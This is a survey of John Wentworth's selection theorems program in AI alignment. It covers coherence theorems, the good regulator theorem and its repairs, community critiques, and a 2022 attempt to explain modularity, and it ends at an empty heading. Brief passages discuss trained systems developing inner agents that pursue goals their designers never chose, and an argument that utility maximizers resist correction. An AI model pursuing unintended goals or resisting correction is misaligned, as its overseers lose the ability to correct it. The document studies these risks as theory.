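# The selection theorems program, 2021–2026: results, reappraisals and criticisms

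## What the program set out to prove in 2021

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the structure or behavior that selection favors when it acts on performance in a broad class of environments. Evolution selects organisms that reproduce, markets select traders that make money, and neural network training selects parameter changes that improve the network's score. If the survivors of such processes tend to share some internal organization, a theorem could predict that organization, even in systems nobody has built yet.

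John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to), introduced the term "selection theorems" in September 2021. *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021), posted on the forum LessWrong, proposed that researchers repair existing results of this kind and prove better ones, until they could use the theorems to understand human values and the agents that might arise inside AI systems. In May 2022, Wentworth called the term a bad name in an interview for the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022).

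The puzzle behind the program came from bacteria and stock markets. Biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions, but their working models of the cell contain only equations for how its chemistry changes over time. The bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. The number of phosphate groups on its surface molecules tracks whether sugar is rising or falling. Wentworth knew of no way to tell from the chemistry whether that number amounts to a belief about the sugar. Markets also puzzled him, because standard theorems seemed to imply that a market nobody can exploit for guaranteed profit must behave like a single rational agent, but economists had shown that even ideal markets need not.

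### Policy, regret and world model

Take the bacterium at one moment, with two actions open to it: swim on or tumble. Suppose that swimming on leads to sugar with probability 0.8 and tumbling with probability 0.4. The bacterium's policy is the rule by which it chooses, and here one number describes it, the probability *q* of swimming on. Its chance of success is

V = 0.8*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*),

and the best achievable value, V\*, is 0.8. Regret is how far a policy falls short of that best. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses a normalized version, δ = 1 − V/V\*. A bacterium that in effect tosses a fair coin succeeds 60 percent of the time and has a regret of 0.25. One that always swims on has a regret of zero.

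A world model is information in a system that is sufficient to predict how its environment will respond to actions. The bacterium that always swims on has no world model and still has zero regret. But if the sugar lies behind the cell half of the time, and the two probabilities are swapped when it does, always swimming on succeeds only 60 percent of the time, while a cell that senses the gradient could succeed 80 percent of the time. To get back to zero regret, the cell needs an internal state that differs between the two situations. Selection theorems about world models rest on this kind of inference: if a system has low regret under varied conditions, it must carry some distinction between them. In this case the distinction is a single bit, which is much less information than a map of the pond.

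### The type signature of an agent

Wentworth opened his founding post by asking for the type signature of an agent. In programming, a function's type signature specifies the kinds of input it takes and output it returns. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a beginner's introduction from 2022, gives the example of "add 1" and "multiply by 2", which share a signature because both take a number and return a number. For agents, Wentworth split the problem into three questions, about representation, interfaces and embedding. Representation concerns the agent's high-level parts, such as goals and a world model, and the data structures that can represent them. Interfaces are the inputs and outputs that connect the parts to each other and to the environment. Embedding is how this abstract description relates to the low-level system that implements it, such as cells or network weights.

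*Understanding Selection Theorems* illustrates the idea with two floor-mopping robots. Robot A treats its current camera image as the state of the room, so when someone holds a photograph of another room up to the lens, it acts as if it were in that room. Robot B remembers the room separately from what the camera shows, and it moves to get a better view. A designer who keeps the prototypes that clean best will end up with robots like B, and so will have selected for a type signature without thinking about type signatures. But the better signature depends on the environment. In the video game Pac-Man, an image of the screen contains everything a player needs, so A's design would work.

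Robot A has another defect. It prefers a polished floor until it has polished one, then prefers the floor bare, so it applies and strips polish indefinitely. A robot that left the floor alone would end up with the same floor and more polish left over. A's strategy is dominated, meaning that some other strategy does at least as well in every respect and better in at least one. The equivalent in gambling is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss.

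Coherence theorems link the avoidance of such losses to the maximization of expected utility, and Wentworth used them as his worked example. Under their assumptions, any strategy that is not dominated is equivalent to choosing the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*),

where the sum runs over outcomes *o*, P gives their probabilities and U scores how much the agent values each. That settles representation: the agent consists of a utility function and a probability distribution. As for interfaces, both functions take in the outcomes of bets, which the environment defines beforehand. Observations come in and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and actions go out. The answer on embedding is thin. The agent may touch its environment only through the bets, and U and P attach to the physical system only by equivalence of behavior. A brain and a lookup table that place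 the same bets get the same U and P, however different they are inside.

The assumptions are demanding too. There must be a resource, such as money, that selection acts on, and every action must be a bet that uses up some of it and may return some. Reproductive fitness is a useful label for organisms, but it is not a physical quantity that an animal can stake. *Understanding Selection Theorems* argues that a good theorem would derive the resource, much as the present ones derive the probabilities. The theorems also leave out internal state that affects preferences. Wentworth described markets as committees of subagents because they have such state.

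A coherence theorem also needs a premise about selection before it can be used to predict what evolution or training will produce. The theorem establishes that a dominated strategy has a superior rival, but not that the process can find it. Wentworth's definition allows a selection theorem to describe optimal systems and leave selection to a separate premise. He considered the combined argument valid in form: if evolution removes dominated strategies, humans should act as if they had utility functions. Humans do not, and he blamed the theorems' implicit assumptions for the failed prediction.

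### The Kelly criterion

Wentworth's list of existing selection theorems included one that really is about who survives. The Kelly criterion applies to a bettor who makes a long series of independent bets and may stake anything up to their whole wealth on each. Suppose every bet pays even money and wins 60 percent of the time. A bettor who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything each round. Expected wealth then grows by 20 percent a round, but the chance of still having any money after ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. A bettor who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth chooses the fraction *f* that makes

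0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*)

as large as possible, which is 20 percent. That bettor's wealth grows by about 2 percent a round in the long run, and no other fixed fraction does better.

The Kelly criterion, which maximizes expected log wealth, gives the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1. It specifies the utility function, which coherence theorems leave open, but it applies to a much narrower environment. Where its assumptions hold, bettors who follow it will come to hold most of the money, so they are the ones an observer should expect to meet. This gives no reason why anyone ought to want log wealth.

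### The good regulator theorem and its repair

The good regulator theorem was supposed to establish something about the agent's internal structure, which neither of these results does. It comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system whose state S varies at random, a regulator that responds with R, and an outcome Z that S and R jointly determine. For a thermostat, S is the weather, R the heating and Z the temperature of the room. They called regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(*z*) log p(*z*), is as low as possible. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

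For the proof, suppose that in some state *s* the regulator responds at random, and that its responses lead sometimes to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes to *z*₂. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is already more likely overall makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore sends each state to a single outcome. If several responses lead to that outcome, all but one can be discarded as needless complexity, which makes R a function of S, written R = *h*(S). Conant and Ashby called a regulator of this kind a model of the system. They concluded that the brain, insofar as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment.

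But a function of S need not vary with S. For example, a deep cellar might stay at 12 degrees in any weather as long as the heating is off. The policy "leave the heating off" then produces one outcome with certainty, so its entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. The policy involves no randomness, so it also meets the simplicity condition. It satisfies the theorem with *h*(*s*) = off for every *s*, yet it holds no information about the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2024 tutorial, makes the same point about regulators that take one value regardless of the system's state. It also repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a flaw in the entropy measure, which counts a thermostat as good if it reliably holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit.

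Later academic work agrees. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write that Conant and Ashby do not strictly show what their title claims, even in their own terms. They prove a replacement theorem, which says that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently with what it senses. These beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop qualifies, but it has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Nayebi calls this the classic pitfall of the theorem: constant policies can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires coordination over several steps.

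Wentworth set out to fix the theorem in early 2021, some months before he named the program. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, he objects that the original proof gives the regulator the system's state S directly, so a device that merely copies its input would count as a model. His milder repair gives the regulator only some data X that bears on S, and it replaces low entropy with high expected utility as the goal. The simplest optimal regulator then acts only on the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's possible states given the data. It behaves as if it computes these probabilities, though it need not contain them. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, from 2025, builds on this version and allows the outcome to depend partly on chance.

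The stronger repair, which Wentworth called the gooder regulator theorem, does concern contents. The regulator receives X, stores some summary M of it, and later receives further information Y that determines which task it faces. Only then does it act, using M and Y. Wentworth's post gives four conditions under which M has to be a model:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximizing expected utility.
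- Information arrives in more than one batch, and the regulator must hold on to some of it until the time to decide.
- Keeping information is costly, so M contains as little as optimal decisions allow.
- The later information can set many different tasks, enough that for any two different posteriors there is some task on which the best response differs.

An example shows why these suffice. In the evening, a forecaster looks at the sky (X) and writes a note (M). In the morning, a bookmaker offers a bet on rain (Y), and the forecaster has only the note to go by. If the bet always came at even odds, the note would only need to record whether rain was more likely than not. If the bet may come at any odds, the note needs more detail. For example, a ticket that costs 65 cents and pays a dollar if it rains is worth buying when the chance of rain is 70 percent but not when it is 60 percent, so those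 two evenings need different notes. Two skies that imply the same chance of rain call for the same decisions at all odds, so a forecaster who must write as little as possible gives them the same note. Therefore M(*x*) = M(*x*′) exactly when P(S | *x*) = P(S | *x*′), which means that the note records only the posterior, up to a choice of code.

This improves on the coherence theorems because M is part of the system rather than a summary of its behavior. It also rules out the cellar trick, since no constant policy is optimal across a rich enough range of tasks. But the setup specifies M in advance. To apply the theorem to a neural network, an investigator must first decide what in the network counts as M, which is much of what they would like to find out. The theorem also covers only a perfectly optimal regulator with a perfectly economical memory, and it gives no bound for one that comes close.

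### What better theorems were for

Three days after the founding post, Wentworth published a wish list, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021). He expected agents to have the shape (A → B) → A, a formula he took from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. A stands for actions and B for outcomes, so A → B is a model that predicts the outcome of an action, and the whole agent takes in such a model and returns an action. Wentworth also hoped to show that evolved agents think in natural abstractions, the high-level summaries that many different minds would be expected to reach, and that their goals are about these abstractions too. The coherence theorems fit people badly here, because much of what people value can't be used to settle a bet.

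He was most interested in whether a system that behaves like an agent also contains separate parts for its goals, its world model and its search for good actions. He guessed that large systems do if they evolve in sufficiently complex environments. He looked for proofs in the modularity of organisms and in broad optima, which are good solutions surrounded by many nearly equally good ones.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, asked Wentworth in a comment on the founding post how the program would solve alignment. Shah could imagine theorems revealing that AI systems turn out aligned by default, but he did not see how they would lead quickly to a solution if the systems were not. Wentworth replied that the biggest contribution would be to the specification of human values. One ambitious approach to alignment is to have an AI learn what people value and then optimize for it. Because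 people make mistakes, the AI can't infer what they want from behavior alone. It also needs assumptions about how human goals work. Wentworth thought that some of the standard assumptions, including utility functions, were wrong, and that theorems about what natural selection produces would offer better-grounded ones. The theorems might also let researchers use the structure of the brain as evidence alongside behavior.

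Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that anyone would choose a model of human values this way. He expected designers to start from what they needed the model to do, such as comparing two models' ratings of the same possible future. Wentworth answered that the thing being modeled may not fit the format designers want. For example, a single best estimate from a probability distribution with two separate peaks will mislead, however convenient its format. His reply is persuasive as a warning, but it does not establish that theorems about selection, rather than psychology or neuroscience, are the way to learn which format fits people.

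The remaining hope was to explain how training produces agents that nobody meant to build. The October wish list takes up an informal argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Choices fixed during training have to work in every situation the system will meet, while choices made in use can depend on the current situation. So when the right action varies a lot and the system can predict it from what it observes, training should favor systems that do some of the optimizing themselves. Such a system might pursue goals its designers never chose. Wentworth wanted theorems that would characterize the pressures under which these inner agents arise and let researchers look for them directly in a trained network. He told Shah that researchers at the time did not even know what kind of thing to look for.

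### The claims and the timetable

Wentworth made the program's boldest claim in the founding post, where he expected that sufficiently good selection theorems would get researchers most of the way through the hardest parts of alignment. He also expected most of the core ideas to merge eventually into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", perhaps a single one, though he did not make the program's usefulness depend on it. The words "sufficiently good" make the first claim almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that the theorems are not good enough yet. Wentworth gave a more usable test in his AXRP interview. Discussing modularity, he said that a theorem built on the wrong concept will need overly restrictive assumptions and give weak conclusions.

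In December 2021 Wentworth published *The Plan*, a roadmap with dates that starts with clearing up basic confusions about agency and ends with building an AI that learns human values and optimizes for them. He would work on abstraction first, and hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, so that engineers could apply them to the inner workings of neural networks. He would then turn to selection theorems, beginning with why evolved and trained systems are so modular, and expected them to provide most of the remaining progress.

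He insisted on proofs, or at least informal mathematical arguments, for a practical reason. One could train many networks, measure their modularity and fit a curve to the results, but the curve would be useful only until an engineer tried something outside the range of the data. If an argument identifies the necessary conditions, researchers can rework it for the new case.

*The Plan* forecast that within about five years, by December 2026, the field would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools. Wentworth expected at least to have a workable paradigm himself, even if nobody else adopted it. He sketched two of the ways this might happen. Researchers might learn to measure abstractions as reliably as a thermometer measures heat. Or they might prove a few big selection theorems and confirm them by experiment, giving them tools to answer questions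 such as what a bacterium's world model is or whether a trained network contains subagents. He gave the whole plan a better than even chance of working in time, with a median guess of ten to fifteen years until artificial general intelligence. He based the five-year figure on gut feeling and on eyeballing the rate of progress.

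## The first reviews, 2021–2024

Rohin Shah drafted a summary of the program for his newsletter and posted it under Wentworth's founding post. People sometimes expected Shah to oppose such work because he had argued in a post that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior. He explained that his complaint was only that coherence arguments need a further assumption, such as the existence of a resource like money that the agent does not value for its own sake. Similarly, he did not expect the program to yield a theorem that derives an existential catastrophe from the bare premise that an agent is intelligent. Any argument from a selection theorem to danger would therefore need another premise, about the system's goals or its training, and that premise would need its own defense.

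Shah still thought the program could improve the understanding of agency. He was more excited about studying specific paths developers might take to artificial general intelligence, but he rated the program above other kinds of alignment research he had seen proposed.

Shah's first draft of the summary presented the theorems as a way to learn the likely properties of the agents people build. Wentworth answered that he cared most about human values, then about agents that training produces by accident, and least about properties that designers aim for. Shah rewrote the summary to match, and his revised opinion leaves out the sentence about catastrophe. Wentworth also pointed out that agents trained on games often have internal state, so Shah restricted his claim about expected utility to agents without such state. The newsletter linked to Wentworth's proposal on October 20, 2021.

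Shah also asked how the theorems would lead to a solution. Wentworth's reply focused on two gaps in knowledge: what kind of thing human values are, and how to recognize an agent inside a network. He added that the theorems might indicate what goals such agents are likely to have and, because they describe selection, how closely any approximate model of human goals is likely to fit.

Suppose a theorem proved that training on long tasks favors networks with a separate store for goals. Engineers would know where to look, but they would still need a way to change the goals stored there. Wentworth had explained well how to identify problems, but Shah had asked how to fix them. Shah replied that he now understood Wentworth's position much better.

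### Steiner on modeling people

Charlie Steiner asked why anyone needed a theorem to choose a model of human beings. He also asked what would stop him from treating a person's beliefs as a list of propositions for one purpose and as probabilities for another.

Steiner used Leonard Savage's theory of decision to show how badly a general theory of agents can fit people. Savage treats an action as a function from states of the world to consequences, and assumes that one can splice any two actions together. So someone who can walk or drive to work must also have the option of walking if a stranger in Lima is asleep and driving otherwise. Nobody considers such actions, and Steiner wanted a model that allowed for the psychological limits on what people consider doing.

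Wentworth took this as a description of his own program, since natural selection produced that psychology and asking what data structure can represent it is a question about type signatures. Steiner then asked how a theorem would resolve the differences between someone who wants only a ranking of actions and someone who wants a utility function and a world model to apply it to. Wentworth expected both people to work internally with whatever structures the theorems suggested. Someone who wanted a ranking could compute the relevant quantity and sort the actions by it. Someone who insisted on a utility function could compute one as an approximation and work out where the approximation holds.

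When Wentworth warned that people may not fit the format a designer wants, Steiner compared this to a problem in machine learning. A programmer labels some of a model's parameters "world model" and others "preferences", then trains the whole model to predict what a person does. With enough computing power, training will somehow pack an accurate simulation of the person into the parameters, but nothing in the training makes the contents match the labels. Steiner's remedy was an inference method that trades prediction error against the complexity of the model.

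The exchange ended with the two agreeing on the danger but disagreeing on the remedy. A penalty on complexity favors short descriptions of a person, but a short description need not have a separate part for what the person wants. A selection theorem might establish that people do have such a part, but in 2021 no theorem did.

### Shimi on how the theorems could fail

In October 2021 Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, examined how a selection theorem would produce knowledge about a real system. He divided such a theorem into a selection pressure, a class of environments and a constraint on the agents that survive.

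The selection pressure may be a mechanism, such as natural selection or training on a loss function, or only a criterion, such as never accepting a Dutch book. Shimi observed that existing theorems tend to use criteria and that people tend to prove them backwards, starting from the behavior they want to derive and looking for a criterion that only agents with that behavior can meet. Such a proof leaves open whether any real process imposes the criterion.

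Wentworth also thought that the existing theorems constrained only behavior. He included the gooder regulator theorem in this criticism, which is a little harsh, since that theorem does specify what the regulator's memory contains. He wanted theorems about structure, because researchers who know how a system solves a problem can better predict how it might fail.

Shimi expected theorems about structure to be probabilistic. A search could always find an ad hoc system that performs well without the structure, so one can prove at most that the search usually finds systems that have it. For example, suppose that 1,000 tangled networks and one modular network solve a task equally well, but the modular solution fills 10,000 times as much of the space of parameter settings as each tangled one. A search that lands on solutions in proportion to their size will find the modular one 10,000 times in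 11,000, or about 91 percent of the time. But real training moves in small steps from a particular starting point, and it may rarely reach the modular solution if tangled ones surround that point.

Shimi listed the places where a critic could attack such an argument. Among them are these:

- The selection process easily finds many systems that lack the structure.
- Systems with the structure are not a majority of those that selection favors.
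- The theorem's way of sampling systems disagrees with what the real process finds.
- The real process differs from the mechanism in the theorem, by enough to change which systems survive.
- The real environments lack the variety that the theorem assumes.

A greater variety of environments makes a theorem easier to prove, because selection can penalize more kinds of mistake, but harder to apply, because the real setting must contain all that variety. Coherence theorems, for instance, require a losing bet for every suboptimal policy. Shimi wanted the smallest class of environments that would still let selection penalize enough mistakes to prove the theorem.

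He had no method for the final step, identifying what a theorem's conclusion refers to in an actual brain or network, which is where he thought most applications of theorems to the real world go wrong. The only commenter on his post observed that many of his points of attack could also serve as experiments.

### A theorem about learning

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linda Linsefors and colleagues, does start from a mechanism. When the paper came up in the comments on the founding post, Linsefors was not sure how useful it would be, and Wentworth replied that it was "definitely a selection theorem". The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. For example, once other drivers know that self-driving cars always drive carefully, they cut in front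 of them, so careful driving takes longer than a trial with unfamiliar cars would suggest.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take one opaque box or take it along with a second box that visibly contains a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the opaque box only if it expects the player to leave the other one alone. In the paper's version, let *p* be the probability that the player takes only the opaque box. That action pays 10*p* on average and taking both pays 5 + 10*p*, so under any fixed policy both boxes pay 5 more. But the policy as a whole earns

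*p*(10*p*) + (1 − *p*)(5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is highest for a player who always takes one box.

The learners in the paper estimate the value of each action and eventually choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner keeps exploring, its policy can settle only on a ratifiable one, meaning that every action the policy takes is optimal given the policy itself. The proof also requires the estimates to become accurate once the policy settles, which holds for Q-learning and other standard algorithms under suitable conditions. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 when the best policy earns 10, a normalized regret of 0.5. Like the theorems Shimi discussed, this result constrains behavior, but it derives the constraint from how the system learns, and the only policy it allows in Newcomb's problem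 performs poorly.

### Agents or artifacts

LessWrong asks its users to review each year's posts a year later. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports 238 voters and 452 nominated posts, of which 149 received at least one review. The founding post received two reviews, both favorable, and appears in the announcement *Prizes for the 2021 Review*.

In a two-sentence review, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, praised the program as a rigorous way to think about inductive biases for agency, meaning a training method's tendency to produce agents when other solutions would also work. She considered it among the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applied directly to systems built by machine learning, though she did not name an application.

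The other review, by a user called DragonGod, ran to several pages and compared the program to complexity theory. Computer scientists can prove how many comparisons are needed by any program that learns the order of a list only by comparing its items. Five items can stand in 120 orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders, and some lists will need a seventh. This holds on any computer, and DragonGod hoped for equally general guarantees about AI safety, especially about what emerges in the limit of ever stronger optimization. A property that selection favors in the limit should become more dependable as systems grow, and limits are often easier to analyze than the stages leading up to them.

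The review's example of a safety result was the negative claim that expected utility maximization conflicts with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. According to a footnote, another researcher, Jessica Taylor, considered this more a research intuition than a theorem.

DragonGod's main criticism was that "agent" is the wrong category. Coherence theorems already fail to describe people and markets because they assume fixed and complete preferences, and a program about agents might repeat the mistake on a larger scale. Base language models, which are trained only to predict text, are powerful but do not fit the traditional picture of an agent. One can call a calculator an agent too, but this doesn't help predict what it will do. The example of base models is strongest for the first stage of training, since developers usually train them further before releasing them as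 assistants or agents.

DragonGod proposed to study artifacts instead, meaning anything an optimization process produces. Constructor theorems would derive an artifact's properties from an objective and a space of possible designs. Artifact theorems would start from a product, such as the human brain, and derive what sort of objective it was selected for. In the only reply from another user, Gyrodiot suggested turning the review into its own post.

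### Whether the wider scope leaves anything to prove

DragonGod's examples of artifacts include the brain, the quicksort algorithm and the number 1.41421356237, an approximation to the square root of 2 produced by Newton's method. It is hard to think of anything useful that holds for all of these. The sorting bound is strong because it applies to a restricted class of programs, and it no longer applies if a program may also read the digits of the numbers it sorts. A constructor theorem likewise needs an objective narrow enough to have consequences.

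With a narrow objective, such theorems do exist, including one for base language models. Training penalizes a model by −log *q*(*w*) when the next word is *w* and the model gave it probability *q*(*w*). If the true probabilities are *p*(*w*), the average penalty is

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Where "rain" follows 70 percent of the time and "snow" 30 percent, the best possible model assigns exactly those probabilities. The result covers the very systems that DragonGod feared agent theorems would miss. But it says nothing about their insides, since an enormous lookup table with the right probabilities would score just as well.

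Artifact theorems face a different difficulty because one product can be optimal for several objectives. In a deep cellar, leaving the heating off is the best way both to keep the temperature constant and to save fuel. Extra assumptions can narrow the possible objectives. In the gooder regulator example, if writing takes effort and the forecaster's note records the exact chance of rain, the forecaster must have been preparing for bets at many different odds. This inference fails if writing takes no effort.

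DragonGod also wanted to leave the details of the optimization process out of the theory, treating any two processes as identical if they share an objective, a space of designs and optimizing power. In the limit, even power would not matter. The experiments by Bell and colleagues count against this. In one of their problems, a traveler chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the traveler's policy, waits in one of the two cities. The reward is 10 for escaping, 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo and 0 for meeting him in Damascus. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two times out of three. A softmax learner, which favors the better-looking action but keeps mixing, reliably found this policy when its randomness faded slowly enough. An epsilon-greedy learner takes the better-looking action except in random trials, which become rarer over time. It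 can't hold a two-to-one mixture, so by the theorem it never settles on any policy.

Both learners face the same rewards but behave differently in the long run. A defender of DragonGod's proposal could answer that the learners search different spaces of designs, but then the description of the space must include the learning rule that the theory was supposed to ignore. The paper also contains a problem in which softmax learners provably fail to converge, so there may not even be a limit to describe. The wider scope therefore leaves plenty to prove, provided the theorems specify the objective and, at least in cases like these, the learning process.

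### Kwa's remark

Thomas Kwa commented around the beginning of 2024, during LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, and regretted that the founding post was a year too old to qualify. He found it valuable, mainly for the lesson that any argument from coherence ultimately has to be an argument about selection. But he had not seen much research on selection theorems in the couple of years since, and related work on inductive biases did not seem to have good applications yet. He wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that stage.

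LessWrong's topic page for Wentworth's term supports his claim. A copy from June 2026 lists twenty posts, five of them from 2021 and eight from 2022. The 2022 posts include a beginner's introduction, a podcast interview, a question to readers and a project announcement. The only post from 2023 appeared in March, and the next appeared on December 14, 2024. That post and another from the same month explain a different group's theorem about causal world models.

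The topic page is an imperfect measure because it lists only posts that someone has filed there. At least six other posts from April to December 2023 link to Wentworth's proposal, so people were still reading it, though links are weak evidence of new results. The page also omits the NeurIPS paper that Wentworth accepted as a selection theorem, but that paper isn't a counterexample to Kwa's claim because the work on it began before the program did. In it, Bell and colleagues thank the organizers of a 2018 AI safety camp on Gran Canaria for supporting the project, about three years before Wentworth proposed the program.

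## The attempt to explain modularity, 2022

The first organized project to come out of the program began at AI Safety Camp 2022. Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague who posts as Avery asked why evolved and trained systems are so often modular, meaning divided into parts with much more interaction within them than between them. Wentworth, whose roadmap had named modularity as the next target after abstraction, mentored them. After the camp, they continued with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

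The attempt started from a mismatch between real and simulated evolution. Animals have separate organs, such as a heart and a liver. Genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution by copying the best designs with random mutations, tend to produce networks in which everything connects to everything else. These networks work, but nobody can identify which part does a particular job. The simulations apparently lacked whatever makes real organisms modular.

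People seem able to keep what they know about the world separate from what they want, at least when they reason abstractly. The team cared about modularity mainly because a trained agent's goals might also form a separate module, which engineers might be able to find and change without disturbing the rest. This would partly answer Shah's question about what to do after using a theorem to locate a problem. The team sketched one such plan: train a weak AI, find its goals, freeze those parameters, then let everything else grow more capable while training continues to favor use of the frozen part. They wrote that they "highly doubt" it would work, and offered it only to show why the subject matters.

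### Modularly varying goals

Biologists' leading explanation was modularly varying goals. If an environment keeps changing one aspect at a time, selection should favor organisms with a separate part for each aspect. For example, temperature and terrain vary more or less independently from place to place. An animal with separate systems for keeping warm and for walking can adapt one without changing the other.

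The main evidence was a 2005 paper by Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who evolved logic circuits in one simulation and small neural networks in another. The neural networks received a black-and-white image from a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns counted as an object on the left half and certain others as an object on the right. When the goal was always to detect an object on the left *and* one on the right, the networks did not form separate modules. When Kashtan and Alon switched the goal back and forth every few rounds between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks evolved one module for each side, plus a small final part that combined their answers and was the only part that had to change with the goal.

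Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, followed this with a model simple enough to solve exactly, which suggests why varying goals also make evolution much faster. Evidence from living things is more disputed. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, reported that bacteria from more variable environments have more modular metabolisms. A later paper put its doubts about that finding into its title, *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*

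To turn the hypothesis into a theorem, the team first needed a definition of modular change. They called a switch between two goals modular if there exist two networks, one good at each goal, whose parameters differ only within a single module. They argued that selection would favor modular networks because these should adapt sooner after each switch. If the module holds a tenth of the parameters, evolution or training has a tenth as many dimensions to explore.

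A commenter pointed out a flaw in the definition, and the team agreed. Many networks need only about 10 percent of their parameters to perform their task. For any two goals, one could therefore put all the working parameters in that 10 percent, leave the other 90 percent idle and identical, and call the change modular. The argument was also flawed, because a tangled network might need fewer changes than the modular one. If going from "and" to "or" takes five altered connections in a modular network, one of the enormous number of tangled networks that also solve the task may need only two.

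The team then failed to replicate the result. The neural networks they evolved on the retina task were not modular, whether or not the goal varied, across many mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents. Unlike the 2005 experiment, theirs left out the logic circuits and used a simpler rule for deciding which networks reproduce. They reasoned that an effect as general as the paper proposed shouldn't depend on such details.

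They suspected that repeating the same switch was the cause. Repetition may select for tangled networks that handle that one switch easily, whereas a modular network's advantage is that it can cope with new changes. They proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set with the same sub-tasks, so that no network gets the same goal twice. They also acknowledged that their setup might be unable to find the modular solutions at all.

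### Connection costs and other explanations

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides explanations of modularity into two classes. Either modularity gives organisms some advantage, such as faster adaptation, or it is a side effect of something else. Selection on wiring is a good candidate for the second kind of explanation. Nerve fibers take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals, so selection for fewer and shorter fibers might produce modules even if modularity itself gave no advantage.

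Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this on the same retina task. They kept the goal fixed at "left and right" and evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs in each of two conditions. Selection was for accuracy alone in the first condition and also for less wiring in the second, though wiring counted only a quarter of the time. They measured wiring by the summed squared length of the connections. Median modularity, on a scale explained below, was 0.42 with selection for less wiring and 0.18 without it. The left and right pixels fed into different modules in 56 percent of the runs that selected for less wiring and in none of the others.

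The networks evolved with a wiring penalty were also better at the task. The median run with the penalty ended with a perfect network, while the median run without it got 98 percent of the images right. When Clune and colleagues took perfect networks from both conditions and changed the goal to "left or right", those evolved with the penalty needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, compared with 65 for the others.

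To find out why accuracy alone had not been enough, Clune and colleagues ran a separate search for the best network at every combination of wiring cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, including many with high wiring cost and low modularity. Perfect networks had to be modular only when wiring cost was low. So on this task at least, no theorem could derive modularity from good performance without a further premise, either about costs or about which of the perfect networks a search is likely to reach. Shimi lists this problem first among the ways a selection theorem can fail.

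Clune and colleagues also tried making mutations that remove a connection ten times as likely as mutations that add one. The networks became neither sparser nor more modular, so the penalty for connections had to affect which networks reproduced.

Unlike the failed replication, their experiments with varying goals did produce modular networks, in their version of the retina task. At its strongest, the effect was about as large as that of wiring costs, but it weakened when the goal changed too slowly. These findings make it less likely that the 2005 result was a fluke, and more likely that the effect depends on the details the team had expected not to matter.

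The team also doubted the explanation based on wiring costs. These costs are plain in a brain but less obvious for an extra signaling molecule in a bacterium, and bacteria are modular too. They thought a related idea fit biology better. Cells mostly affect their neighbors, through chemical and mechanical signals, so any group of cells that has to interact a lot must stay small and close together.

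A third explanation is specialization. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) noted that a single genome often has to produce several patterns of gene activity, as when the same genes build both a leaf and a petal. If the patterns partly overlap, modules let a new one evolve without damaging the old ones. This explanation doesn't require a fluctuating environment. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018), simulated gene networks had a mean modularity score of −0.16 when selected for one pattern and 2.46 after selection for a second.

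But a 2015 study of hosts and parasites, *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, describes simulations in which modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes were involved in the contest. That change brought the model closer to Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's, but the two still differ in several ways, including whether the target patterns come one after another or at the same time. This was discouraging for a program aimed at theorems about broad classes of environments. Each cause produces modules in some simulations, and nobody had a general account of which features of a simulation matter.

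### What to measure

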